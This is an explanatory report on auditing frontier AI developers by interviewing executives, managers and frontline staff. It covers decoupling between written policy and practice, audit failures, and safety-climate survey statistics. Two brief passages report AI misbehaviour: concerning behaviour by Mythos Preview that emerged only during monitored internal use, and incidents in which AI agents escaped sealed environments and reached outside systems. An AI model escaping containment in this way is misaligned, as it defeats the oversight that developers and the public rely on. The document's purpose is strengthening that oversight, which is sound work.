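# Auditing the governance of AI developers through interviews at every level of the company

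## What does it mean to audit a company by interviewing every level?

In a cross-level interview audit, an auditor checks how an organisation is run by asking executives, managers and frontline staff matched questions, then comparing their answers with each other and with the organisation's records. Frontline staff are the people who do the work a rule governs. At an AI developer, they include researchers, engineers, evaluators and security staff.

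Suppose a developer's written policy requires each new model to pass a test for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, before staff may use it in their own work. An auditor asks three people what happened with the latest model and gets three different accounts, though each person may be telling the truth as they know it. The chief executive says that the test always comes first. A manager says that it usually does, but that a team facing a deadline can ask for a waiver, and that she signed one in the spring. An engineer says that the company's internal tools give staff access to each new model by default as soon as it appears. He had used this one for nine days before he heard that somebody was testing it, and he doesn't know of any waiver.

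The setting is realistic. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models let their own staff use them for weeks or months before any public release, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*; Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. For this reason, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that testing before public release is not an adequate safeguard. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal use. One company answered before, one answered after, and one said that only certain tests came before. One said it had no formal risk management requirements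 for internal use. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment and to end a kind of waiver, its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

### Audits, documents and interviews

ISO, the international federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far an organisation meets a set of requirements. The requirements can come from a law, an industry standard or the company's own policies. If the evidence shows that the company does not meet a requirement, the auditor has found a nonconformity.

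At an AI developer, the most important of these requirements are usually in its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one. California's SB 53 now obliges large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" such a framework, so a company that publishes one but doesn't follow it fails to meet the law's requirements. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the law also covers catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models.

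The cheapest way to check is a document review, which means reading policies, procedures, minutes and records against the standard, without asking or watching the people who use them. In the invented case, the reviewer finds an approved policy, a signed test report for every model and perhaps one tidy waiver form. These all look fine even though daily practice differs from the formal rules, a separation scholars call decoupling. A sharp reviewer who compared the date on the test report with the access log would catch the problem without talking to anyone, but an interview gives the auditor a reason to open that log rather than one of the many others.

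*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks as written, and its results show the limits of relying on documents alone. One company earned 75% for having a strong risk culture, based on passages about building risk awareness into the daily work of engineers and managers. That score is fair for the text, but it isn't evidence of what the engineers do. In the same passages, the company credits interviews with engineering teams with revealing "early warning signs of risks, and internal safety practices", so this developer at least seems to accept that its own documents leave something out.

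How tightly the auditor scripts the interviews matters a good deal. In a structured interview, everyone hears the same questions in the same words and order, which makes answers easier to compare. An open interview is a free conversation. In a semi-structured interview, the auditor asks everyone a fixed set of core questions but can follow up on the answers. If the auditor asked only a structured question, such as "Does your team follow the testing policy?", the engineer, who has never overridden anything, could honestly say yes. An open conversation might bring out the default setting, but unless someone raised the same matter with the chief executive, the auditor would have no second answer to compare with the engineer's.

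Semi-structured interviews therefore suit the job best, but the core questions need to stay the same at every level. *Qualitative Research Methods in Chronic Disease* describes interviewers who decide the wording and order of their questions as they go. That is harmless in a study of one group of people, but in a comparison between levels, two answers may differ only because the questions did.

Proposals for auditing AI developers already include interviews. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine the company as a whole rather than single models. The second of their four levels of assurance is a months-long audit in which auditors would interview staff in safety, security, policy and product to learn "how decisions are made in practice vs. policy". They expect such interviews to reveal, for example, a habit of cutting corners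 in a particular area. Their sample runs across departments, while a cross-level audit also samples from the top of the company to the bottom. Without that, a safety manager, a security manager and a product manager could all describe the waiver without any of them knowing about the default setting.

### Climate, culture and two pictures of work

Researchers who study safety at work have two terms for what such interviews pick up. Safety climate is employees' shared perception of how much safety counts in practice, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Safety culture is the deeper set of values and habits that shape how an organisation handles danger, and studying it takes interviews and observation. *Patient safety and safety culture in primary health care* describes climate as what is happening in an organisation and culture as the reason why. If most engineers at the invented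 developer tick "testing comes before speed here", their answers show its climate, while its culture includes the fact that nobody there ever found it odd for access to come on by default.

Many authors use the terms interchangeably, and *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* reports more than 51 definitions of safety culture. Readers therefore learn very little from the phrase "weak safety culture" in an audit report unless the auditor also says who did what.

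Research on safety climate also gives a reason to treat managers as a separate level. In *Importance of safety climate, teamwork climate and demographics*, Zaheer, Ginsburg and colleagues (2018) surveyed 183 nurses, allied health professionals and clerks at a hospital in Ontario. They started from the premise that staff judge senior management and their own supervisors separately. Where staff thought senior leaders gave safety poor support, a supportive supervisor made a bigger difference to how safe they thought patients were. The study covered only one hospital, and its outcome was the staff's own opinion. It also excluded anyone in a leadership role, so it recorded how staff saw their leaders but not how leaders saw staff, and a cross-level audit needs both.

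A second distinction, from ergonomics, is between work as imagined, which is how managers and procedures describe it, and work as done, which is how people carry it out. In the case, the chief executive has described work as imagined and the engineer has described work as done. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, explains why the two differ. People can easily correct a wrong idea about their own work, because they notice the mismatch within the day. But people who write rules for others' work do so at a different time and place, with information that is "incomplete, delayed and partly obsolete", and they get little feedback that would help them correct the rules.

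### Four kinds of gap

A gap between levels is a systematic difference in what people at each level believe, know or do about the same matter. It helps to sort gaps into four kinds.

- In a gap of knowledge, staff do not know the rule, or people higher up do not know what has become of it. The engineer has never heard of the waiver. The chief executive may not have either.
- In a gap of belief, everyone knows the rule but the levels judge the risk differently. The manager sees the new model as a small update to one that passed in January. A security engineer thinks that a model able to break into networks is dangerous on its first day inside the company's own.
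- In a gap of priority, the levels disagree on what wins when safety and speed conflict. The chief executive says that the test wins. The manager has noticed that nobody ever gets thanked for a late launch.
- In a gap of practice, the work departs from the rule. Access comes on before the test.

One episode can involve several of these kinds, and one kind can lead to another. Whoever chose that default setting may have cared more about speed than about the policy, while everyone hired since has inherited it. Separating the kinds is still useful because they need different fixes. Training helps people who do not know a rule, but not a manager who knows it and has concluded that her bosses would rather she skip the test than miss the launch date.

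They also call for different evidence. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* describes interviews as a way to learn about experiences, opinions and motivations, "as opposed to facts or behaviours". Knowledge, belief and priority are mostly in people's heads, so an interview is close to direct evidence of them, provided people speak frankly. It is less direct evidence of practice. The engineer's remark about the default setting is a claim about a computer system, and an auditor can check it against the access log in an afternoon. ISO counts a statement as audit evidence only if the auditor can verify it.

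### Why a gap is not yet a failure

People at different levels see different things, so their answers can conflict without anyone being wrong. The chief executive sees launch decisions, the manager sees exceptions, and the engineer sees settings. They may also be talking about different models. Brundage and colleagues note that a frontier developer runs many systems at once, including successive versions of a model in training, research models, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The chief executive may be describing the flagship while the engineer is describing a research version that the policy never covered. The auditor has to rule this out before calling the difference a gap.

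If, as Hollnagel argues, rule-writers can never fully foresee other people's work, then every organisation has gaps of practice, however well run it is. Finding one therefore does not show whether a company is well or badly run. Hollnagel says such a gap "may or may not be problematic" and is mainly useful as information about how people really work.

Some departures from the official process are also improvements. Suppose the official test takes three weeks and examines the model only in a chat window. The engineers instead give a dozen colleagues access in a sealed environment, log everything the model does, and find problems that the test would have missed. In *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, Hollnagel and Clay-Williams say people should compare work as imagined with work as done without assuming that either is right, and should never respond to a difference by making the work comply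 with what was imagined.

For an AI developer, "never" seems too strong. Outsiders rely on the published rule, and in California the company has a legal duty to comply with it. If the engineers' method is better, the company ought to change the rule openly. Until it does, the auditor should record a nonconformity, even where the unofficial method is safer. Improvised fixes can also hide problems. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes how hospital staff often work around an obstacle without reporting it, let alone fixing it. The people above them then go on believing that the procedure works.

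A gap becomes a governance failure when the company lacks a control it thinks it has against a serious danger, and the people with the authority to fix this do not know or do not act. By that standard, the default setting may or may not be a failure. If the engineer's model was a weaker variant of one that had already passed, the rule is merely untidy. But if the model could attack networks and the chief executive was telling the board that the test always comes first, this is a governance failure even if nothing bad has happened yet.

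### Why agreement proves little

If all three people had said that the test comes first, the auditor would have learned less than it might seem. They could all be repeating the same training slide, which would make their answers one piece of evidence rather than three. Close-knit teams also tend to keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. Brundage and colleagues cite this pattern, known as groupthink, as a reason to bring in outsiders.

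Staff at every level can correctly report that a rule was followed and still misjudge the danger. Before wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own), Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of whether the model behaved as intended. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. An auditor who asked at every level whether the review had come first could have heard a truthful yes each time without learning anything about the behaviour that emerged later.

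Mistakes about containment are probably similar. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped sealed environments and reached outside systems because of weaknesses in developers' monitoring and containment. Executives and engineers might all have told an interviewer the week before that the environment was sealed. Only triangulation, which means checking a finding against other kinds of evidence gathered independently, can catch an error that everyone shares. In this case, someone would have to test the environment by trying to break out of it.

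An invented case cannot settle whether differences between the accounts given at each level reveal governance failures that documents miss. Convincing evidence would have to come from real organisations where the documents looked sound, executives and staff described the same safeguard differently, and that difference pointed to something that later went wrong or that somebody caught in time. The evidence would also have to show roughly how often the same differences occur in organisations where nothing goes wrong.

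## Why can a company's documents look sound when its practice is not?

Some companies lie. Human Rights Watch (2022) describes consultancies that prepare factories in retail supply chains for labour audits by coaching workers and managers on their answers and helping to produce fake paperwork. Deception was more likely when the factory knew in advance that the auditors were coming. But documents can also look sound at a company where everyone is honest.

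### Rules adopted for outsiders

The best-known account of decoupling is by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argue that lawmakers, professional bodies and investors expect a proper organisation to have certain things, such as a personnel department or a safety committee. An organisation that has them looks legitimate, which brings it money, recruits and some protection from blame, whether or not the committee makes the work any safer.

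General rules fit particular tasks badly, and rules from different outsiders can conflict. A company could drop a rule and lose legitimacy, or enforce it and slow everybody down. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations often avoid both by keeping the rule in writing, letting staff decide how to do the work, and not inspecting that work too closely, since close inspection would expose the mismatch between the rules and the work. People inside assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith. A school, for example, can document its teachers' certificates and its pupils' attendance without anyone measuring what the pupils learn.

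The invented AI developer from the previous section fits this account, and nobody there acted in bad faith. The policy team wrote the testing rule with regulators and customers in mind. The tools team switched on access by default because staff kept asking for it. Nobody was responsible for comparing the rule with the default setting.

Meyer and Rowan's paper is theoretical and has no data on how common decoupling is. It probably also understates the effect a rule adopted for show can have. Once a developer has published a promise, an engineer can cite it in a meeting or, in California, the attorney general can cite it in court.

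### Audits that check the checking

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, explains in *The Audit Society* (1997) why audits often fail to expose decoupling between an organisation's documents and its practice. Auditors cannot watch all of an organisation's work, so they examine its own system for controlling that work. They ask whether there is a procedure, whether somebody signs to confirm it, and whether somebody else reviews the signatures. They look at the work itself mainly to support a conclusion about that system. The organisation learns what auditors need and rearranges itself to supply it, which Power calls making itself auditable.

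Such an auditor might also confirm that a committee at the invented developer reviews the signed test reports each quarter, but would still not learn when staff first got access to the model.

Hummerdal's *Safety Audits Differently* lists complaints he has heard from people who work with safety audits. They say that audits encourage people to create "acceptable images of work" instead of improving the work, and that injuries continue on well-audited projects. These are opinions rather than measured findings. *Artefacts of risk management*, in Risk & Regulation, raises a related question about risk registers, the lists in which organisations record their risks and who is handling them. A register helps people manage a risk, but it also helps them show later that they did their jobs. The article leaves open the question of when showing this distracts them from managing the risk.

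Paperwork also piles up. For *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues held three focus groups with construction safety practitioners and visited 11 building sites to study clutter, meaning safety effort that takes time without making work safer. Drawing on earlier research, they explain that clutter accumulates because safety tasks are easier to add than to remove, and accidents lead to new tasks, while very little prompts anyone to remove old ones. They warn that extensive paperwork can create a false sense of security where the actual safeguard is missing, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet established a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries.

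Examining the control system is still a reasonable place to begin. Financial auditors examine it too, but they also follow a sample of transactions from order to payment. An auditor of an AI developer could pick three models and follow each from the end of training to its first use by staff. Power's criticism applies most strongly to audits that skip this second step.

### Plans that could not work

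Sometimes people follow the document faithfully, but the plan in it could never have worked. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans fantasy documents. His cases included plans for cleaning up enormous oil spills and for evacuating the area around a nuclear power station. The planners had little or no experience of such events, so they reasoned from smaller and more familiar ones, but their plans still reassured the public.

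In an interview with Kell, *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, the safety researcher Ben Hutchinson gives the example of Pike River, a New Zealand coal mine where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010. The owners presented the mine's ventilation plan as following the best international standards, and its controls looked sensible. In practice the plan could not serve its purpose, but a manager who knew it existed had less reason to worry about gas.

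Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, suggest how a document can leave people in more danger than if it didn't exist. Contracts and rules often forbid work from starting until someone has written a plan or risk assessment. Hutchinson and colleagues call a document that removes this obstacle an "enabling device". If the assessment is poor, the work goes ahead anyway, and everyone involved believes that someone has dealt with the risk. This argument too is theoretical, so it shows how the harm could happen but not how often it does.

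A safety report on a new AI model could easily become an enabling device if the company required the report before launch but would go ahead whatever it contained. An auditor can test for this by asking whether any such report has ever delayed or changed a launch.

A document review can still catch a fantasy document if the reviewer knows the subject. A good ventilation engineer might have seen from the Pike River plan that it would not work. A reviewer who doesn't know enough about the subject can check that the plan has all the required headings but can't judge what is written under them. If no one knows enough to judge a plan, as may be true of plans for containing an AI system more capable than any before it, the company can at least run a drill.

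### What studies of audits have found

Two studies by Hutchinson and the safety scientists Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae test these ideas against real audits. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, went through 44 reports on major accidents. They looked for counterfactuals, which here means investigators' statements about what an audit could have done but didn't. They found nine kinds of failure, which they sorted into four groups:

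- Audits misjudged how much a threat mattered.
- Audits did too little about known problems that were getting worse.
- Confusion about what an audit was for, and what it covered, got in the way of managing problems.
- Audits neglected critical hazards and concentrated on paperwork over operations, or ended up "failing silently", which means missing a threat while praising the company's performance.

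Only the last group closely matches Power's complaint. Where a problem was already known, the auditors needed somebody to act on it rather than an engineer to tell them about it. In a paper on process safety, Gyenes describes one accident of each sort. In the first, managers received study findings that could have served as early warnings but did nothing. In the second, at a chemical plant, an internal and an external audit both missed flaws in how the plant identified hazards. Interviews at every level might have helped at the chemical plant. In the first case, they could have shown only that managers knew, which is useful for assigning responsibility but would not by itself have prevented the accident.

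The 44 reports all concern accidents, and their writers already knew the outcome, which makes it much easier to pick out the warning signs that mattered. Le Coze and Dupré, in *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits*, count this "retrospective fallacy" among the reasons why the debate over whether complex systems inevitably produce accidents remains unsettled. The same weakness affects Food Safety Magazine's observation that most of the companies in its list of recent food poisoning outbreaks had acceptable or better audit scores. If nearly every food company passes, nearly every company behind an outbreak will have passed too. That is a good reason to put little weight on a pass, but it doesn't show how many outbreaks the audits prevented.

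The other study, *Audit masquerade* (2024), avoids some of this problem by starting from audits instead of accidents. The three researchers examined 327 corrective actions, the fixes companies are supposed to make after an audit. The study found only a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety, according to The Safety of Work, a podcast on which Hutchinson discussed it. Asked whether audits make work safer, Hutchinson answered "Possibly, but it depends."

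A company's safety paperwork can be in order while its site is dangerous. When Kell was chief executive of a construction firm, he visited one of its sites, where staff proudly showed him their safety folders, all up to date. Then he looked outside and saw that the edge of a raised deck had no handrail. He didn't need an interview to find the hazard, but an auditor who only worked through the folders might have asked for a better form and left the edge open.

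Wassenaar (2024), in *Twice as likely to die*, a review of safety auditing in New Zealand, partly blames generic checklists. If the criteria don't match a company's own risks, the corrective actions may not address its real problems. Wassenaar recommends that auditors compare the written process with what they learn from observation, interviews and groups of workers. Some auditors told Hutchinson that a site can be made to look better for the day of the audit, and that they sometimes have to accept evidence that technically meets the requirement even though they know deep down that it is "not quite right".

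### What nobody writes down

Suppose that the records are honest and the auditor knows the subject. Some of the facts that matter most will still be missing.

One reason is that managers sometimes waive a requirement aloud. A manager who says "Go ahead, we'll run the test on Monday" has granted an exception without filling out a form. A reviewer who finds only one form in the waiver file, from the spring, concludes that exceptions are rare, and is more confident of this when the file is well kept.

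A company's documents can also look sound because staff don't raise their concerns. An incident log can be empty because there were no incidents or because people have stopped reporting them, and the log alone doesn't show which. HSSIB's *Culture follows structure* (2026), from the body that investigates patient safety in England, describes staff silence as "a rational adaptation to the environment" where an organisation has not created the conditions for speaking up. On this view, incidents could go unreported even at a company that hires conscientious people.

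Pressure seldom appears in the official record either. No committee writes in its minutes that a launch date is fixed whatever the tests show. Employees infer it from who gets promoted and whose objections visibly annoy the boss. Private messages may contain traces of the pressure, and an auditor with access to them could learn a lot, but a review of policies and formal records does not cover them.

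A company's documents can also look sound when few employees know the rules in them. An auditor can't tell from a policy's text whether the whole company follows it or only its writer has read it. Training records help a little, since they show who finished the course, though not who remembers any of it. Boeing's safety procedures, for example, complied with official requirements, but many of its employees did not understand them.

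Companies also leave facts out on purpose. ISHN's *What if OSHA asks for your audits* reports on American companies in the late 1990s that feared the federal workplace safety regulator would obtain their internal audits. "Findings are written in very ambiguous, benign terms," one company said in a survey. Another destroyed its findings as soon as it had a plan to fix the problems. The consultancy that ran the survey supported a bill to keep such audits from the regulator, so it had an interest in collecting these answers, but the answers also reflected badly on the companies that gave them. AI developers may well do the same as the law gives outsiders more power to demand their documents, which would make those documents less useful as they became easier to get.

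### Why auditors still need documents

Interviews also have serious weaknesses, and documents make up for several of them. The engineer at the invented developer remembers using the model for nine days before he heard about the test, but it might have been six or twelve. His memory may have shifted since he learned that the date mattered, whereas the access log gives the date and minute that the system recorded at the time. Another auditor can open the same log a year later, see who has changed it, and reach the same answer.

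Documents can also expose a false account. If the chief executive insists that the test always comes first, but the log shows that staff had access on the 3rd and the test began on the 12th, the auditor has stronger evidence than one person's word against another's. Such evidence matters more because a company can coach people for interviews. The consultancies in the Human Rights Watch report worked on the factories' answers as well as their papers.

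Records have these advantages much more than policies do, though. A policy states what a company intends. Records, such as logs of who used a model, tickets in the system where engineers track their tasks, and the raw output of tests, are evidence that somebody did something. A reviewer who reads only policies, however carefully, learns about work as imagined and has to go to the records for evidence of work as done.

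Some records are also stronger evidence than others. An automatic computer log is harder to shape than a form that somebody fills in for an auditor to read. A signature on a checklist doesn't prove that anyone did the checks. People may also misreport numbers without meaning to, as some hospital units have done with infections. Even an automatic log records only what somebody chose to include. If it covers the company's main platform but not the research team's machines, a missing entry proves nothing about the research team.

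Who picks the records also matters. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and point out that auditors rely more heavily on what the company gives them at the lower levels. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. They add that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so each finding should include the conditions under which it stops being valid. For example, a log from last month may be reliable but describe a model that is no longer in use.

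### What a document review can and cannot find

With full access to records and enough expertise, document reviewers can in principle find most failures that leave a trace, such as a missing rule, two rules that contradict each other, a framework that falls short of the law, or a promised fix that nobody carried out. They can even detect many spoken waivers indirectly. If access was granted before the required test and no form explains why, either somebody waived the rule or nobody applied it. Reviewers can therefore find most gaps in practice if they ask for the right records.

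Choosing between those two explanations is harder, because the log does not show whether the engineer knew the rule, whether his manager had told him to ignore it, or whether the chief executive knew what was happening. Records can often show that a control is missing, but whether this is a governance failure also depends on what the people in charge knew and did. An email might prove that the chief executive had heard about the default setting, but if she never heard about it, there will be no email to show that.

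## Do executives and frontline staff rate safety differently, and does the difference predict harm?

If the records don't show what the chief executive knew, an auditor can ask her and compare her answer with the engineers'. Researchers have made similar comparisons for decades, mostly with questionnaires and mostly in hospitals. Questionnaires are cheaper than interviews and produce answers that are easier to count, but respondents can't explain their answers. Some of these researchers also compared the answers with injury records, which makes it possible to test whether a gap between executives and frontline staff predicts injuries.

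### How a safety climate survey works

The method goes back to Dov Zohar, a psychologist at the Technion in Israel, who first defined safety climate in 1980. According to *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, Zohar criticised managers for habitually blaming workers for poor safety and wanted them to take responsibility for improving the climate.

In a typical survey, people rate their agreement with a list of statements from 1 to 5, and researchers average the answers. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, gave factory workers two such lists. Statements in the first list began "Top management in this plant" and ended with phrases such as "Reacts quickly to solve the problem when told about safety hazards" or "Considers safety when setting production speed and schedules". Statements in the second began "My direct supervisor" and ended with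 phrases such as "Refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule".

They used two lists because top managers write the policies, while supervisors decide how to apply them when production is behind schedule. A supervisor who tells people to skip a procedure whenever production falls behind can create a poor safety climate in one group, even if the company's directors are sincere about safety.

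The study covered 3,952 workers in 401 work groups at 36 plants, and 88% of the workforce took part. Over the next three months, observers made seven unannounced visits to each group and recorded how often people worked safely. A safety inspector separately graded how well each plant controlled its hazards. Plants whose workers rated top management higher tended to get better grades (correlation 0.46), and groups that rated their supervisor higher tended to work more safely (0.38). Once Zohar and Luria took the supervisor's score into account, top management's score no longer predicted how safely a group worked. This fits their view that directors' priorities reach workers mainly through supervisors.

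Supervisors sometimes departed from company policy to favor safety. Of the groups whose score was far from their plant's, 84% scored higher than the plant, which Zohar and Luria interpret as supervisors caring more about safety than top management did. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with their averages, since workers gave supervisors 3.37 out of 5 and top management 3.69, though workers rated the two on different statements.

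All these answers came from workers, so the study shows how workers see two levels of management. To learn whether the levels rate safety differently, researchers also have to ask the managers.

### Managers see a safer workplace

*Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals* (Singer, Falwell and colleagues, 2008) compared survey answers from senior managers, supervisors and frontline workers at 92 hospitals, with 18,361 respondents between March 2004 and May 2005. It counted an answer as "problematic" if it was inconsistent with a good safety climate. Compared with senior managers, frontline workers gave problematic answers 4.8 percentage points more often (1.4 times as often), and supervisors gave them 3.1 points more often (1.25 times as often). The differences were consistent across seven of the eight aspects of climate in the survey.

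The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which helped pay for the study, gives the underlying rates in *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level*. The overall difference there is 5.2 points rather than 4.8, probably because the lower figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between hospitals.

| Problematic responses | Senior managers | Frontline staff |
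|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12.4% | 17.6% |
| Fear of blame or punishment for mistakes | 18.8% | 33.8% |
| Safety norms in the unit | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| All questions, nurses only | 11.5% | 19.1% |
| All questions, physicians only | 16.1% | 17.0% |

The overall gap between managers and staff was fairly small, and most answers at both levels were favorable. The gap was much wider for fear of blame. 30% of respondents had come across at least one instance of unsafe care, and that figure hardly varied by level. Managers and staff therefore seem to agree more about how often things go wrong than about what happens to people who make mistakes.

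The researchers suggest that nurses and physicians differ because physicians who become managers mostly keep treating patients, while other senior managers typically stop working at the bedside. If so, distance from the work matters more than rank, and a research director who still trains models at an AI developer might answer much as an engineer would.

In a later round of the same survey, reported in *Perceptions of Hospital Safety Climate and Incidence of Readmission* (Hansen, Williams and Singer, 2011), "senior manager" meant anyone who described themselves as a department head or above, so the results are only a rough guide to what chief executives think. For *Patient Safety Climate in 92 US Hospitals*, the researchers surveyed every senior manager and physician but only 10% of other workers, and 52% of those approached replied. People who had given up on the hospital may have ignored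 the survey, in which case the real gap between senior managers and frontline staff is wider.

Middle managers' ratings do not always fall between those of executives and frontline staff. *Differences in hospital managers', unit managers', and health care workers' perceptions* (2016) compared how 215 hospital managers, 245 unit managers and 1,105 health care workers at 98 hospitals viewed protection against airborne hazards. The workers were less positive than both groups of managers about management's commitment, their own involvement and their training. But unit managers were more positive about how well management supervised the workers' protective practices, probably because they do much of this supervising and so were partly rating themselves. An auditor should expect the same from any manager assessing a control that she runs.

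Managers can also be the more critical group. *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China* reports that managers gave slightly fewer problematic responses overall, but more on psychological safety (roughly, being able to speak up without negative consequences). On that measure, their rate was 11.4%, compared with 7.0% for physicians and 6.5% for nurses. Another survey, *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China*, found an adjusted overall rate of problematic responses of 7.45% for managers and 10.19% for physicians.

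Managers often rate safety higher than workers do outside health care, too. Marín, Lipscomb and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of safety climate across construction personnel*, surveyed 26 Colombian construction companies and found that site managers rated safety higher than supervisors and workers did. *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries* reports higher scores among managers and supervisors than among workers in Tanzania. It would therefore be ordinary for an auditor to find that executives rate safety somewhat higher than engineers do.

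### Measuring agreement and gaps

A difference between two averages means little if the people at each level disagree among themselves. The most common index of agreement within a group is

$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{A^2 - 1}{12}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the group's answers, $A$ is the number of answer options, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance to expect if people chose among the options at random. With five options, $\sigma^2$ is 2, so a group whose answers have a variance of 0.5 scores 0.75. Complete agreement scores 1, and random answering scores about 0. Researchers often require 0.70 before they treat a group's average as a shared view. In Zohar and Luria's study, the median was 0.84 for plants and 0.80 for work groups.

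Zohar and Luria also explain that the index has a weakness because people tend to use only part of the scale. If everyone picks 3, 4 or 5 whatever they think, the scale effectively has three options and $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.67. The same group then scores 0.25 instead of 0.75.

The intraclass correlation, ICC(1), shows how much it matters which group a person belongs to:

$$ICC(1) = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

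Here $MS_B$ measures the variation between groups, $MS_W$ measures the variation within them, and $k$ is the number of people in each group. The result is roughly the share of all variation in the answers that comes from differences between groups. Zohar and Luria report 0.22 for plants and 0.17 for work groups. (They also report that $MS_B/MS_W$ was 4.39 for plants, which by this formula would give only about 0.03 with 110 workers per plant, so they may have calculated the 0.22 in some other way.)

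The gap between levels is simply the managers' score minus the frontline score, $D = M - F$.

Suppose an auditor at the invented AI developer asks all 8 executives and a random sample of 60 frontline staff whether they agree that no team gets a new model before the test is finished. Seven executives (87.5%) and 33 frontline staff (55%) agree, a gap of 32.5 percentage points.

The auditor has spoken to every executive, so the executive figure has no sampling error. The frontline figure has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 / 60}$, or about 6.4 points, and a 95% margin of error of about 12.6 points. The real gap is probably between 20 and 45 points. Interviewing all the executives does not narrow that range, and their answers may still be wrong or change over time. If one more executive had disagreed, the gap would have been 20 points.

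With only two answer options, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. The executives' answers have a variance of 0.125, so their $r_{wg}$ is 0.50. The frontline score is about zero. One dissenter among eight executives puts their score well below the 0.70 threshold, which is a good reason not to apply that threshold to a small group answering yes or no.

Now suppose the 60 staff came from six teams of ten, and the numbers agreeing in each team were 9, 9, 8, 3, 2 and 2. ICC(1) is then 0.40, which is very high. In the first three teams 87% agree, almost the same share as among the executives, and in the other three 23% do. The frontline average of 55% doesn't describe any team. The auditor should ask what the last three teams do differently, but a report that gave only the gap between levels would hide the difference between teams.

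The margin of error also depends on how the auditor samples teams. If she had picked those six teams out of fifty instead of sampling from the whole staff, the margin would more than double, and she could hardly rule out a gap of zero. Differences between teams may be especially large at AI developers. Zohar and Luria found that detailed, repetitive procedures leave supervisors less room to interpret company policy, and AI research is much less repetitive than factory work.

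### Whose answers track harm?

*Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* (Singer, Lin and colleagues, 2009) compared 91 hospitals' answers to the 2004 survey with patient safety indicators in Medicare records from 2005. These indicators are events that may point to unsafe care, such as bed sores, bleeding after surgery and infections (AHRQ, *Hospitals with better safety climates have fewer events that can potentially harm*). Hospitals whose frontline staff rated the safety climate better had fewer of these events, but senior managers' ratings did not predict them.

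Hansen and colleagues found the same pattern at 67 hospitals in the share of patients readmitted within 30 days. Frontline workers' views of the safety climate were associated with readmissions, but senior managers' views were not. Physicians' answers were related to readmissions after heart attacks, and nurses' answers to readmissions for heart failure, a chronic condition in which a lot depends on the arrangements for care after discharge, many of which nurses handle. An auditor could infer that the most useful person to interview about a control is whoever does the work it is supposed to govern.

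The finding that managers' views predicted nothing may reflect noise, because a hospital has few senior managers. Even if the survey reaches all of them, one or two unusual answers can shift their average and hide a real relationship. A significant result for one group but not the other doesn't show that the two groups differ significantly. The two studies also share an author and a questionnaire, so they are not fully independent.

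Other studies have had mixed results. In *The Missing Link*, Lyon (2007) tested whether the level of safety climate, or how widely staff shared it, predicted caregiver injuries and patients' outcomes after surgery in a national sample of hospitals. The data supported neither hypothesis. *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes*, a study of US fire departments, links each extra point for supervisors' support for safety to 5% lower odds that a firefighter reported an injury in the past year. Each extra point for management's commitment was linked to 2% lower odds.

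### Does the gap add anything?

Frontline answers could predict harm even if comparing them with managers' answers added nothing. AHRQ reports that hospitals with the largest gap between senior managers and frontline workers tended to have the worst climates. Part of this result is arithmetic, because low frontline ratings both widen the gap and lower the hospital's overall score. That makes it weaker evidence that a large gap is itself a symptom.

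If managers at three companies all rate safety 4.2 out of 5, and frontline staff rate it 4.0 at the first, 3.5 at the second and 2.9 at the third, the gaps are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.3. The company with the lowest frontline score must have the largest gap, because each gap is 4.2 minus the frontline score.

The same thing happens, less completely, when managers' scores vary. If the two scores vary equally across companies and have a correlation of $\rho$, then the correlation between the gap and the frontline score is

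$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

This correlation is −0.71 when the two scores are unrelated and still −0.50 when $\rho$ is 0.5. The hospital result is open to this objection because frontline answers seem to dominate the overall climate score. The overall rate of problematic responses was 17%, close to the frontline rate of 17.6% and far from the managers' 12.4%.

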